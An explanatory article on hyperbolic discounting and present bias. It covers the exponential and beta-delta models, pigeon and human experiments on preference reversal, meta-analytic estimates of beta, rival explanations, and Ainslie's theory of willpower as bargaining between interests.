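# Hyperbolic discounting and present bias: why preferences reverse over time

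## What is hyperbolic discounting, and why does it make preferences reverse?

Hyperbolic discounting is a way of valuing delayed rewards in which the discount rate falls as the delay grows. An extra week counts for much more when the choice is between today and next week than when it is between a year from now and a year and a week from now. Psychologists and economists use the idea to explain why a person prefers a larger, later reward ("larger-later") to a smaller, earlier one ("smaller-sooner") while both are far off, then takes the smaller one when it is close. They call this switch a preference reversal if only the passing of time caused it. Present bias, the other standard account of this behaviour, is extra weight on what happens now compared with every later time.

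Unpleasant tasks produce the same pattern as rewards. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a choice between seven hours of a disagreeable job on 1 April and eight hours of it on 15 April. In February, virtually everyone would pick the seven hours. When 1 April arrives, most people would be inclined to put the job off and accept the extra hour. They offer this as common experience, without data, but it shows that a model has to reproduce a change in choice even when the options and the information stay the same.

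### Discounted utility and the condition for consistency

Both accounts depart from a model called discounted utility, which the economist Paul Samuelson set out in a short note in 1937. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, trace it to Frank Ramsey's work of 1928 as well, and describe it as economists' working model for much of the twentieth century. A person gives each period a utility, a number for how good that period is for her, multiplies it by a weight that shrinks with delay, and adds up the results:

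U = u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …

Here δ (delta) is a number between 0 and 1. The weights 1, δ, δ² and so on make up the discount function, which gives a reward's present weight at each delay. Economists call this exponential discounting because each further period multiplies the weight by the same δ.

Samuelson said little about whether people really discount exponentially. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that the 1937 note was mainly an attempt to measure utility, and that choice over time was a means to that end. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that economists first treated exponential discounting as a convenient approximation and later came to treat it as an axiom of rational behaviour.

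However, *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) gives a good argument for singling it out. Strotz imagined somebody who makes the best possible plan for spending a fixed stock of wealth and is free to reconsider it later. If she keeps to the plan when everything turns out as expected, her preferences have what economists now call time consistency. Strotz concluded that in general she will not keep to it, and that only one kind of discount function guarantees that she will.

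A discount function f(D) gives the weight on a reward at delay D, with f(0) = 1. If a second reward comes L days after the first, its weight relative to the first is f(D + L)/f(D). As the days pass, D shrinks and L stays fixed. If the ratio changes as D shrinks, the ranking of some pair of rewards will reverse. To rule that out for every pair, the ratio must be the same at every D, including D = 0, where it equals f(L). So f(D + L) = f(D) × f(L), and the only continuous discount functions that satisfy this have the form f(D) = δᴰ, which is exponential discounting. Strotz reached this result by calculus and explained that the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 must be the same in 1956 as in 1957. He saw no reason why anybody's tastes should naturally take this form. He guessed that most people start life overvaluing what is near and learn from parents and social pressure to plan as if they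 did not.

Strotz's result allows discount rates to change over time, as long as the changes are tied to calendar dates. A person might give special weight to champagne next 26 September because the date is a certain distance away, or because it is his birthday. Only the birthday remains a reason as the date approaches. Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, makes the same point with a father planning in 2008 for his eight-year-old daughter. He discounts her consumption by 10 per cent a year until 2015 and by 5 per cent a year after that, because he expects her impatience to change. The rate between 2015 and 2016 is 5 per cent whether he considers it in 2008 or in 2014, so he has no reason to change his plan.

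Now suppose he applies 10 per cent to the next seven years, counted from whenever he is choosing, and 5 per cent to the years beyond. He compares a benefit of 100 in 2015 with one of 107 in 2016. In 2008 he prefers the later benefit, because the year between the two is discounted at 5 per cent and 107/1.05 is about 102. In 2014 he prefers the earlier one, because that year is now discounted at 10 per cent and 107/1.10 is about 97. The two percentages are the same as before, but his preference reverses because the rate for each year now depends on how far away it is.

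Rasmusen shows that a schedule of discount rates tied to calendar dates can give exactly the same weights today as a hyperbola. We therefore cannot tell from a single day's choices whether a person's preferences will reverse, unless we assume that the rates do not depend on the date.

### The hyperbola at work

The psychologist James Mazur gave the hyperbolic discount function its usual form in 1987:

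V = A/(1 + kD)

A is the size of the reward, D the delay, V the value now, and k a number that is larger for people who discount more steeply. The denominator is what one unit of savings would grow to over the delay with simple interest at rate k. An exponential discounter divides by what it would grow to with compound interest, which is far more over long delays.

Suppose a person can have a reward worth 60 on one date or a reward worth 100 thirty days later, and k is 0.05 per day. Sixty days before the first date, the smaller reward is worth 60/(1 + 3) = 15 to her and the larger 100/(1 + 4.5) = 18.2, so she plans to wait. When the first date arrives, the smaller reward is worth its full 60 and the larger, still thirty days away, is worth 100/(1 + 1.5) = 40, so she takes the 60. Her preference switches x days before the smaller reward, when the two values are equal: 60/(1 + 0.05x) = 100/(2.5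 + 0.05x). Cross-multiplying gives 150 + 3x = 100 + 5x, so x = 25.

| Days before the smaller reward | Hyperbolic: 60 | Hyperbolic: 100 | Exponential: 60 | Exponential: 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15.0 | 18.2 | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| 40 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 17.7 | 11.8 |
| 25 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 28.0 | 18.6 |
| 10 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 44.2 | 29.5 |
| 0 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 |

The preference reverses because the thirty-day gap between the rewards reduces the larger reward's value more when the rewards are near. On the last day, the gap takes 60 per cent off that value. Sixty days earlier, it takes off only 27 per cent, because the denominator has grown to 4 and another thirty days add only 1.5 to it. Preferences don't reverse for every pair of rewards. With these figures, she would wait even on the last day if the later reward were worth more than 150.

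The exponential columns describe somebody who, like her, values the 100 at 40 on the last day, which implies a discount factor δ of about 0.97 per day. This person prefers the 60 at every distance. The ratio between the two values is 60/(100 × δ³⁰), or 1.5, whatever the value of x, because the days before both rewards shrink both values by the same factor. Two exponential curves with the same δ therefore never cross. Ainslie (2010) points out in *The Core Process in Addictions and Other Impulses* that with any other discount function, some pairs of curves do. The exponential discounter in the table is still impatient. She gives up 40 to get her reward thirty days sooner, but she never regrets or revises that choice, so steep discounting does not by itself make preferences reverse.

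### From the matching law to birds that removed a temptation

The hyperbola came out of animal laboratories. In 1961 the Harvard psychologist Richard Herrnstein let pigeons peck at two keys that paid out grain at different rates, and found that the birds divided their pecks in about the same proportion as the grain they got from each key. Psychologists call this the matching law. Shin-Ho Chung and Herrnstein extended it to delay in 1967: the birds favoured a key in inverse proportion to the time its grain took to arrive. George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who worked with Herrnstein, saw what this meant for a single choice between two rewards. If value is inversely proportional to delay, then a plot of value against delay is a hyperbola, and adding the same delay to both rewards can turn the preference round. (Strict inverse proportion would make an immediate reward infinitely valuable. The 1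 in Mazur's denominator prevents that.)

Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green tested the idea in 1972. Their pigeons could have two seconds' access to grain immediately or four seconds' access after a four-second wait, and they took the two seconds. The experimenters then added an earlier choice between two keys. After a delay of T seconds, one key led to the same pair of options and the other led only to the larger, later reward. When T was short, the birds pecked the first key and then took the smaller reward, but when T was long, they pecked the key that committed them to the larger one. Mazur's formula reproduces this pattern. With k at 1 per second, the smaller reward is worth 2 and the larger 0.8 when the smaller is available immediately, but ten seconds earlier they are worth 0.18 and 0.27.

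In Ainslie's 1974 experiment, a pigeon that pecked a key got a small helping of grain immediately, while one that held off got a larger helping later. Most birds pecked nearly every time. Ainslie then lit a key of another colour some seconds beforehand, and the only effect of pecking it was to keep the tempting key from becoming available. Three of the ten birds came to peck it consistently, and they stopped when it no longer had that effect. In *Annotated Bibliography*, a guide to his own work, Ainslie concedes that only a minority learned to do this but stresses that their learning was robust, and he takes this to show that they were motivated to prevent their own later behaviour.

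That is a fair description of what the birds did, though it may suggest more foresight than is needed to explain the result. Over many trials they had learned what each key led to, and at that distance from the food the larger helping was worth more to them, so the discount curve alone would explain the early peck.

In *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981) tested whether six pigeons would change their preference between the same two rewards as both were moved further off. One key gave a short period of access to grain after D seconds, and the other gave a longer period after D + 4 seconds. Each trial lasted sixty seconds whatever the bird chose, so taking the quick reward did not bring the next trial any sooner. As D increased from 0 to 12 seconds, all six pigeons switched from the shorter access to the longer. In a later study, *Commitment using punishment*,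 the smaller reward remained available, but on one of two branches it was followed by a blackout. The further ahead the pigeons chose between branches, the more they preferred the one with the penalty. Some still occasionally took the smaller reward and got the blackout.

These results are strong evidence against exponential discounting in pigeons, and they show that preferences can reverse without language or culture. They are weaker evidence for hyperbolic discounting, because any discount curve whose rate falls steeply enough with delay would produce the same reversal. The birds in the 1981 experiment were also hungry, kept at 80 per cent of their normal weight, and chose between delays of a few seconds.

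### The beta-delta model

Economists mostly work with a simpler formula. It keeps exponential discounting and adds one further factor, β (beta), which applies to everything that is not immediate:

U = u₀ + βδu₁ + βδ²u₂ + βδ³u₃ + …

Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the formula in 1968. Ericson and Laibson explain that Phelps and Pollak used it to describe how one generation weighs its own well-being against that of its successors, so u₁ stood for the next generation's utility. In 1997 David Laibson applied the formula to one person deciding how much to save, and u₁ became that person's utility in the next period. He called it quasi-hyperbolic discounting. The name has caused some confusion, and Rasmusen complains that what economists call hyperbolic discounting usually contains no hyperbola.

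The formula is ordinary exponential discounting when β is 1, and it describes a person with present bias when β is less than 1. Dividing the whole formula by β doesn't change any choice. The present then has a weight of 1/β, which is 2 if β is one half, and the future keeps its normal exponential weights.

A numerical example shows the difference in shape. Rasmusen takes β = 0.8 and δ = 0.96 with periods of a year, which gives weights of 1, 0.77, 0.74 and 0.71 for the present and the next three years. A hyperbola with k = 0.1 per year gives 1, 0.91, 0.83 and 0.77. Both reach 0.63 after six years, but the beta-delta weights drop sharply in the first year and then fall exponentially, by 4 per cent a year, while the hyperbola's rate of decline keeps slowing. As a result, the hyperbola still gives a weight of about 0.09 at a hundred years, and the beta-delta formula only about 0.013.

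Preferences also reverse at different times under the two discount functions. In the choice between 60 and 100, suppose β is one half and δ is 1. Before the first date, both rewards lie in the future, so the person compares 30 with 50 and intends to wait. On the date itself, she compares 60 with 50 and takes the smaller reward. She changes her mind only when that reward becomes immediate, whereas the hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.05 changed hers twenty-five days earlier. As long as both dates lie ahead, a beta-delta discounter's preference between them stays the same. The model's predictions therefore depend heavily on whether "now" lasts an hour, a day or a month, which Ericson and Laibson list among the field's open questions.

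### Naive and sophisticated agents

People may or may not foresee that their preferences will reverse. According to Strotz, someone who fails to recognise the inconsistency becomes a spendthrift, while someone who recognises it will either bind herself in advance or plan around her future changes of preference. Economists now call the first person naive, meaning that she believes her future selves will share her present preferences, and the second sophisticated, meaning that she knows exactly how they will choose.

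O'Donoghue and Rabin compare the two using the example of a person who must write a report on one of four Saturdays. The local cinema shows a better film each week, and writing the report means missing that day's film, a loss of 3, 5, 8 or 13. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever she writes it, so it does not affect her choice of date. If δ is 1 and β is one half, a loss today counts in full and any later loss counts half. This value of β is for simple arithmetic, not an estimate from data. Each Saturday she can write the report or wait, but she cannot commit to a later date.

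An agent without present bias compares 3, 5, 8 and 13 at face value and writes the report on date 1. The other two agents weigh what they would give up by acting now against what they expect to give up by waiting.

| Date | Cost of acting now | Naive: cost of waiting, as she sees it | Sophisticated: cost of waiting, as she sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 (half of 5): waits | 2.5 (half of 5): waits |
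| 2 | 5 | 4 (half of 8): waits | 6.5 (half of 13): acts |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (half of 13): waits | 6.5 (half of 13): would wait |
| 4 | 13 | must act | would have to act |

In her column, the naive agent expects on date 1 to write the report on date 2, which looks like a smaller loss, at 2.5 against 3. When date 2 comes, she prefers to wait until date 3, and on date 3 she prefers to wait until date 4. That is the last date, so she has to write the report then and misses the best film of the four.

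The sophisticated agent reasons backward from date 4, when she would have to do the job. On date 3 she would put it off, since the felt cost of waiting is 6.5 and the cost of acting is 8. So on date 2 she knows that waiting would mean waiting until date 4, and she does the job at a cost of 5 rather than face a felt cost of 6.5. On date 1 she can safely wait a week because she knows she will act on date 2. Both agents wait on date 1 for the same reason and with the same numbers, but only the sophisticated agent correctly predicts when she will do the job.

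Foresight can also leave a person worse off. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's reversed example, the person has a coupon for one film, and the values 3, 5, 8 and 13 are immediate pleasures. An agent without present bias waits for the last film. The naive agent plans to do the same and skips the first two, but on date 3 she takes the 8 because half of 13 is only 6.5. The sophisticated agent foresees that she would give in on date 3. On date 2 she would therefore compare 5 with half of 8, and take the 5. Knowing this, on date 1 she compares 3 with half of 5, and uses her coupon on the worst film. If she could commit on date 1 to seeing the last film, she would, because even at half weight 13 is worth more to her than 3.

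## Do people discount this way?

Ainslie and Herrnstein's pigeons switched their choice when only the delay to the food changed. In 1995, Kirby and Herrnstein reported much the same for people. In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, they offered 36 people choices between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one, and varied the delays. As both delays grew shorter, 34 of the 36 switched from the larger reward to the smaller.

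That result is nearly unanimous, but it doesn't show that people abandon their plans. Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012), in *Four days later in Cincinnati*, class the experiment as cross-sectional, meaning that people judge near and distant pairs at one time. Discount rates tied to calendar dates, like those of Rasmusen's father, could produce the same answers even if people never changed their minds, so researchers have to ask the same people again later to find out whether they do.

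### Asking the same people twice

Read and colleagues did this by email. In their first experiment, 128 people chose every Tuesday for four weeks between amounts such as £20 within a day and £21 a week later, and each week about one participant in fifteen received what he or she had chosen. In the second, 201 Americans chose between a $20 Amazon gift certificate in three weeks and a $21 certificate in five. Three weeks later they unexpectedly got the chance to choose again, with the $20 now arriving within the hour. (The researchers took turns sleeping so that one of them could always send it.)

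Present bias predicts that when people change their minds, they will mostly switch to the smaller amount once it is imminent. In the first experiment, 44 changes went that way and 42 went the other way. In the second, the figures were 19 and 20.

The cross-sectional pattern appeared in the first experiment. In the first week, 47 per cent of people took the smaller amount when it was available immediately, compared with 38 or 39 per cent for pairs further in the future. But when those later pairs came due, still only 37 to 41 per cent took the smaller amount. The same people therefore showed the pattern that Kirby and Herrnstein had found, but not the change of plan that researchers often infer from it.

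Earlier studies that had people choose twice conflict with one another. Ainslie and Haendel (1983) offered patients in a substance-abuse programme some money on Friday or 25 per cent more on Monday. Read and van Leeuwen (1998) had people choose a fruit or junk-food snack a week ahead and again just before eating it. Sayman and Öncüler (2009) offered money to MBA students during a course on negotiation.

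| Study | Options | Switches to the sooner or more tempting option | Switches the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ainslie and Haendel | Money, 3 days apart | 26 | 4 |
| Read and van Leeuwen | Junk food or fruit | 70 | 5 |
| Sayman and Öncüler | Money | 29 | 66 |
| Read and colleagues, first experiment | Money, 1 week apart | 44 | 42 |
| Read and colleagues, second experiment | Gift certificates, 2 weeks apart | 19 | 20 |

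Read and colleagues suspect that peer influence explains part of the conflict. The patients could have talked each other into having cash for the weekend, and the MBA students could have talked each other into the better return. This is a guess, but the patients' result has another weakness: their first choice did not bind them, and repeat participants would have known this. The snack result is the clearest reversal of the five. However, reading it as discounting requires an extra assumption about the long-term effects of chocolate and apples, because they are not simply a sooner and a later reward.

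Proponents of hyperbolic discounting objected that the participants had remembered their first answers and repeated them. Memory might explain why most people stuck to their choices, but not why those who switched did so equally in both directions. Others replied that sums of money prompt people to do mental arithmetic and give the patient answer they have learned to give. Read and colleagues saw no reason to treat the impatient answer as more fundamental. The arithmetic argument is reasonable, but those who make it concede that money, the reward in most of the experiments, is a poor reward for testing the effect.

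A stricter test is to predict where a given person's preference will reverse. Glautier and colleagues tried this in a preregistered study, *In Search of the Preference Reversal Zone*, using hypothetical sums of £820 and £1,000. They estimated each person's discount rate for each sum, then wrote questions on which that person's fitted hyperbolic curves predicted a reversal. They did the same with exponential curves, which can also predict a reversal if the smaller sum has the higher rate. The 107 people in the analysis hardly ever switched. On the questions where either model predicted a reversal, they mostly took the smaller sum whether the payments were near or further off.

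The predictions failed partly because they extrapolated from short delays to long ones. Delays averaged about four months in the first stage and more than four years in the second, and people were less patient over the long delays than the curves implied. The questions may also have missed some reversals at delays in between. The researchers had excluded well over half of those who finished the first stage, either for erratic answers or because their rates ruled out an exponential reversal. The study therefore shows that a fitted hyperbola is a poor guide to when a person's preferences will reverse, but not that reversals are rare.

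People also change their minds for reasons other than present bias. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) compared people's choices at different dates with their choices from near and distant pairs on the same date. About half of those whose choices changed over time had ranked the near and distant pairs the same way, so present bias could not explain their change. Conversely, a quarter of those whose choices stayed the same had ranked the pairs differently. In Read and colleagues' second experiment, one woman who switched to the immediate $20 said she had since realised her husband's birthday was coming up.

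### Money, food and work

Unlike a pigeon given grain, a person given money doesn't have to consume it right away. Someone who takes $20 today may spend it next month, and someone who chooses to wait can still buy lunch today with her other money. Her choice between two payment dates may therefore depend on her bank balance or credit card interest, and be weak evidence of when she wants to enjoy things.

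Participants may choose an immediate payment because they doubt that a delayed one will come. Harrison and Lau argue in *Is the evidence for hyperbolic discounting in humans just an experimental artefact?* that many experiments offer a choice between immediate cash and a promised later payment, and so mix up impatience with distrust. A common remedy is a front-end delay, which postpones the earlier payment too, so that both are promises. Harrison and Lau cite an experiment in which leaving out a 30-day front-end delay raised the measured discount rate by 28 percentage points, although the margin of error ran from 3 to 52 points. However, a test with no immediate payment cannot detect whether people give extra weight to immediate rewards.

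The other difficulty is that twice as much money is usually less than twice as good. If a person finds 100 now and 121 in a year equally attractive, her discount rate seems to be 21 per cent. But if her satisfaction rises with the square root of the amount, she is comparing 10 with 11, and the rate is only 10 per cent. James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger addressed this in 2012 with the convex time budget, which lets people split a sum between two dates at an interest rate the experimenter varies. The more quickly extra money loses its appeal, the more evenly a person will spread it, so experimenters can estimate both her discounting and the curvature of her utility from the same choices. They took care to make the payments equally trustworthy and convenient, and found no present bias for money.

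*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) pooled 220 estimates obtained with this method. They showed present bias on average but varied widely between studies. For money, the estimates depended on how long people had to wait for the supposedly immediate payment.

Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2014), in *Discounting Behavior*, used a different correction with 413 adults from across Denmark. Participants chose between lotteries, which showed how quickly extra money became less valuable to them. They also chose between dated payments of 1,500 kroner or more, from two weeks to a year apart. About half could have the earlier payment immediately, so the experiment could test for present bias. The average discount rate was 9 per cent a year (5.6 per cent in a 2011 draft), and the study found no support for the beta-delta model. Some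 flexible hyperbolic curves fit slightly better than an exponential, but the rates barely fell with delay.

About six months to a year later, 182 of the same Danes repeated the tasks. Harrison, Lau and Yoo (2024), in *Constant Discounting, Temporal Instability, and Dynamic Inconsistency in Denmark*, estimated an average beta of 1.002 in the first round and 0.989 in the second, where 1 means no present bias. But the yearly discount rate fell from 10.9 to 7.5 per cent, so the choices were not consistent over time. The average Dane had become more patient, which is not the change that present bias predicts.

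The alternative is to measure something that people have to experience on a particular day. In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger had participants divide tedious computer work between two dates, once in advance and again when the earlier date arrived. The same people also made choices about money, which showed very little inconsistency over time. They were considerably more present-biased about work.

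In an experiment with low-income Chinese students, Cheung, Tymula and Wang found that participants allotted 7 per cent more money to the sooner date when they chose on that date than when they chose in advance. For food, the increase was 4.2 per cent. They suggest that earlier studies missed present bias for money because those studies' better-off participants had few self-control problems. Students short of cash may also spend a payment on the day they receive it, which would make their choices about money similar to their choices about food.

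### How large is beta?

The best summary of this evidence is *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025), which covers 86 studies. It estimates an average beta for money of 0.938 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972), after correcting for selective reporting, researchers' tendency to report results that show an effect. For rewards other than money, beta was 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857), with no sign of selective reporting. Present bias for effort was stronger than for money but weaker than for rewards such as food.

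These numbers determine which later rewards a person will plan to wait for and then give up. With delta set to 1, she plans to wait for any later reward L that is larger than the sooner reward S. Once S is immediate, she takes it if S is greater than βL, that is, if L is less than S/β. Her preference therefore reverses only when L lies between S and S/β.

A person with the average beta for money, 0.938, will drop her plan to wait if waiting earns her less than about 7 per cent, because 1/0.938 is about 1.07. For other rewards, the average beta is 0.750, which raises the limit to about 33 per cent. The confidence intervals put these limits at roughly 3 to 10 per cent for money and 17 to 56 per cent for other rewards. Average present bias therefore reverses only close decisions. With a beta of 0.75, for example, the person who had to choose between 60 and 100 would wait for the 100 even on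 the last day. If delta is below 1, the same limits apply to the premium that remains after ordinary discounting.

The £20 and £21 in Read and colleagues' experiment differ by 5 per cent, which is within the limit for preference reversals over money. Someone with a beta of 0.938 would value the later £21 at no more than £19.70 and take the £20. Yet 53 per cent of the participants waited for the £21 when they could have had the £20 within a day. Either a gift certificate in the inbox did not feel like an immediate reward, or most of these people had a beta closer to 1 than the average. Similarly, an average beta of 0.75 could come from a population in which half have no present bias and half have a beta of 0.5. The second group would reverse their preferences for premiums of up to 100 per cent.

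There are reasons to be cautious about both averages. In a 2021 draft, Cheung and colleagues used 62 papers and estimated a corrected beta for money of 0.87, so the estimate has since moved towards 1. Only 13 of the 81 estimates in that draft concerned anything other than money. Present bias was stronger among adults in general than among university students. Oddly, it did not differ significantly between real and hypothetical choices. Still, the gap between money and other rewards is in the direction we would expect if present bias applies to experiences and money is a poor substitute for them.

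### Rival explanations

People may reverse a preference because they have learned something. Read and colleagues discuss a study by Christensen-Szalanski (1984) in which some women who had planned to give birth without anaesthesia changed their minds during labour. Researchers often cite it as an example of hyperbolic discounting, but nearly all the women who changed their minds were first-time mothers, who might well have underestimated the pain. Those who had given birth before mostly kept to their plans.

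Appetite may also explain some reversals. According to George Loewenstein's theory, the smell of frying bacon creates a craving even if the bacon will take a while to cook. People can usually see and smell food that is within reach, so the effect of these cues is easy to mistake for an effect of time. This would explain why the snack study found so many more reversals than the gift certificate study.

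Daniel Read proposed in 2001 that the length of an interval matters more than when it begins. Under this effect, which he called subadditivity, people discount more in total over two short intervals than over one long interval that covers both. Suppose somebody takes 20 per cent off for any six-month wait and 30 per cent off for any one-year wait. Two successive six-month waits leave 64 per cent of the value, but a single one-year wait leaves 70 per cent. If an experimenter asks her to choose between money now and money in six months, and then between money now and money in a year, her yearly discount rate appears to fall from 36 to 30 per cent. But her choice between two fixed dates depends only on the gap between them, which never changes, so her preference will not reverse.

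Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that discount rates can also fall with delay when someone does not know how likely a promised reward is to be lost. Suppose the yearly risk is either 1 per cent or 5 per cent, with equal probability, and she discounts only for this risk. The chance that the reward survives one year is the average of 0.99 and 0.95, which is 0.97, so she discounts by 3.0 per cent. Over a century, the chance is the average of 0.99¹⁰⁰ and 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.186, equivalent to a constant risk of 1.7 per cent a year. The average rate falls because the high-risk case contributes almost nothing to survival over long periods. If the reward is still there after fifty years, there is about an 89 per cent chance that the yearly risk is 1 per cent.

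Her discount function has the hyperbolic shape, but her plans are consistent. When she first compared year 50 with year 51, she was already assuming that the reward would last until year 50. If it does, she has learned only what she had already taken into account, so her preference doesn't change. She would reverse it only if she ignored the evidence that the reward had lasted, or if each new choice came with a new unknown risk. As Read and colleagues point out, this kind of uncertainty produces the cross-sectional pattern without the change of plan, which is the combination they found in their first experiment.

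The most radical challenge is that much of the pattern has nothing to do with time. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) asked people to value delayed payments, such as $50 in twelve months, and "atemporal mirrors" of them, such as $50 shrunk twelve times by 4 per cent and paid immediately. The correct value of a mirror falls exponentially with the number of steps, but people undervalued mirrors with a few steps and overvalued those with many. Their apparent impatience fell as steps were added, 86 per cent as steeply as it did with real delays. People who made larger errors on the mirrors also tended to give more extreme answers about delays, with a correlation of 0.34.

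Two further tests support this. Impatience fell only a tenth as much among choices that people felt sure of and repeated when asked again as it did among the rest. When Enke and colleagues wrote the amounts or dates as arithmetic problems that people had to solve under time pressure, the answers became more hyperbolic. Subadditivity appeared equally in the mirrors and only among people unsure of their answers, so Read's effect seems to be part of the same difficulty with arithmetic.

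Fitting the beta-delta model to the mirrors gave a beta of 0.85, although nobody was waiting for anything. That is more apparent bias than the meta-analytic average for money, so calculation errors could in principle account for all of that average. But Enke and colleagues' own data also show a small present bias for money that these errors do not explain. When both payments moved several months into the future with the gap between them unchanged, people became more patient by about 3 to 4 percentage points a year. The mirrors showed the opposite, and the increase in patience was no stronger among unsure participants. Complexity also does not readily explain the choices of the pigeons, whose two rewards were always four seconds apart.

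Some language models also give present-biased answers. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning step by step increased present bias in one small model and made a somewhat larger one more patient. The models discounted three to eight times less steeply than people, and it is not yet known whether a hyperbola describes their choices.

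### Gyms, brain scans and addiction

Outside the laboratory, the best-known evidence comes from health clubs. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied more than 7,000 members of three American clubs in a 2006 paper. Members on a monthly contract of over $70 went about 4.3 times a month, so they paid more than $17 a visit when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. People who are naive about their present bias would be expected to do this, because they think they will exercise more than they do. But general overconfidence would have the same result, and some members may have chosen the flat fee so that they wouldn't have to pay for each visit. The study is good evidence that people mispredict their own behaviour, but only indirect evidence about their discount functions.

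In 2004 Samuel McClure and colleagues scanned people choosing between gift certificates. Regions associated with reward were more active when one of the options was immediate, while parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex were active whatever the delay. They took these to be separate systems corresponding to beta and delta. Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher disputed this in 2007. In their scans, activity in the same reward regions tracked how much each person valued a delayed reward, whether the delay was short or long, which suggests a single valuation system. In 2010 they added a 60-day front-end delay to a set of choices. According to Glautier and colleagues, most people did not change their preference even where a hyperbola predicted it, and those who did were as likely to move in either direction. The scans show where the brain registers value, but researchers still have to infer the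 shape of the discount function from people's choices.

Addiction research has found a robust link between steep discounting and smoking, drug use and problem gambling. But clinicians care about relapse, in which a person resolves to abstain and then does not, and steep discounting alone cannot produce that. If discounting is hyperbolic, its steepness affects when a person switches to the smaller, earlier reward. In the choice between 60 and 100 thirty days later, the switch comes 45 − 1/k days before the smaller reward, where k is the discount rate. That is 25 days if k is 0.05 and 35 days if k is 0.1. Pope and colleagues found a similar difference in 2019: smokers, who discounted more steeply, needed a longer delay before both rewards to prefer the larger one. But they compared groups, and did not check whether each smoker switched at the delay predicted by his or her own discount rate.

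## What can people do when they expect to change their minds?

A smoker who expects to want a cigarette tomorrow can throw the packet away tonight. George Ainslie has been more interested in how a smoker can keep the packet and still refuse to smoke, which is hard to understand if people simply take whatever they value most at the moment. His explanation, picoeconomics, treats the smoker as a series of bargainers who want different things at different times.

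### Today's choice as a forecast

Ainslie calls the parties to this bargain interests. A person has one interest in being healthy next year and another in smoking now, and each survives because it is sometimes rewarded. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his 2001 book, *Breakdown of Will*, describes the will in this theory as the bargaining situation itself, not a separate organ. *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* (Ainslie, 2012) describes the relationship between interests as limited warfare because they also share some goals. For example, someone who wants to get drunk tonight may want to be sober for the rest of the week.

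Bargaining becomes possible when the same choice recurs. For example, a person with k at 0.05 per day might choose between 60 now and 100 in thirty days, and face that choice again every thirty days. If she settles several of these choices at once, she compares the total present value of the smaller rewards with that of the larger ones.

| Choices settled together | All smaller rewards | All larger rewards |
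|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 84.0 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 136.8 | 135.6 |
| 9 | 141.4 | 142.5 |
| 12 | 152.7 | 159.7 |

She loses 20 by waiting in the first choice. In the second, the rewards are thirty and sixty days away and worth 24 and 25 to her, so she gains 1 by waiting. The next seven choices each add between 2.3 and 3.4, and by the ninth her total gain exceeds the 20 she lost. Considering the choices together in this way is called bundling. It doesn't change an exponential discounter's preference, because the ratio between the values of the two rewards is the same in every pair and therefore the same for the totals.

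But unless somebody holds her to the whole series, she would rather take the 60 today and wait every time after that. With nine choices, this plan is worth 162.5 to her, more than the value in either column. The plan will look just as attractive next month, and the naive agent in O'Donoghue and Rabin's example misses the best film for this reason.

According to Ainslie, she is held back because she doesn't trust herself to follow the plan. Her best evidence of how she will choose next month is how she chooses now. If she takes the 60, she has to expect to keep taking it, so today's choice puts all the later rewards at stake.

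This works only if her forecast changes a great deal. Seen from today, always waiting in the eight later choices is worth 21.1 more than never waiting in them. Waiting today leaves her 20 worse off, so it is worthwhile only if it raises her estimated chance of waiting in all the others by about 95 percentage points. If the choice recurs monthly for five years, the later gain is 65.5 and a rise of 31 points is enough. The theory therefore suits smoking or debt, where the choices have no obvious end, much better than a short series.

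Ainslie compares this bargain between present and future selves to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best if both cooperate, but each is tempted to defect in any round. Players can sustain cooperation by retaliating against defectors. The philosopher Michael Bratman, in an essay collected in *Faces of Intention* (1999), objected that a later self cannot punish an earlier one, which is gone by the time the later one acts. Ainslie replies that the bargain doesn't need retaliation. A recovering alcoholic who drinks tonight immediately loses some of her confidence that she will stay sober, and without that confidence she has little reason to refuse a drink.

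He supports the reply with a thought experiment that he and John Monterosso published in 1999. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. Refusing today's cigarette then seems pointless. If the angel instead says that she will never smoke again after today, the cigarette seems harmless. Ainslie concludes that her choice matters only as a precedent. The example shows that her future smoking is what is at stake. It doesn't show that today's choice is only evidence about that future, because the angel also removes any influence the choice could have on it. In ordinary life, a lapse that lowers her confidence can help cause the next one. This effect is enough to support Ainslie's reply, and she doesn't have to mistake a sign of future abstinence for a cause of it.

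### Personal rules and what they cost

A person who groups choices like this under a principle, such as never drinking, has what Ainslie calls a personal rule. Such rules are vulnerable to exceptions. An alcoholic may decide that New Year's Eve doesn't count, but then her birthday might not count either, or Saturdays. A bright line, a boundary she can't cross without noticing, makes such excuses harder. Such a line exists between some drinking and none, but not between a moderate dinner and a large one.

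Ainslie uses this to explain why most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually quit, while only 5 per cent of overweight dieters keep the weight off. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the figures come from separate studies and dieters also have to cope with hunger.

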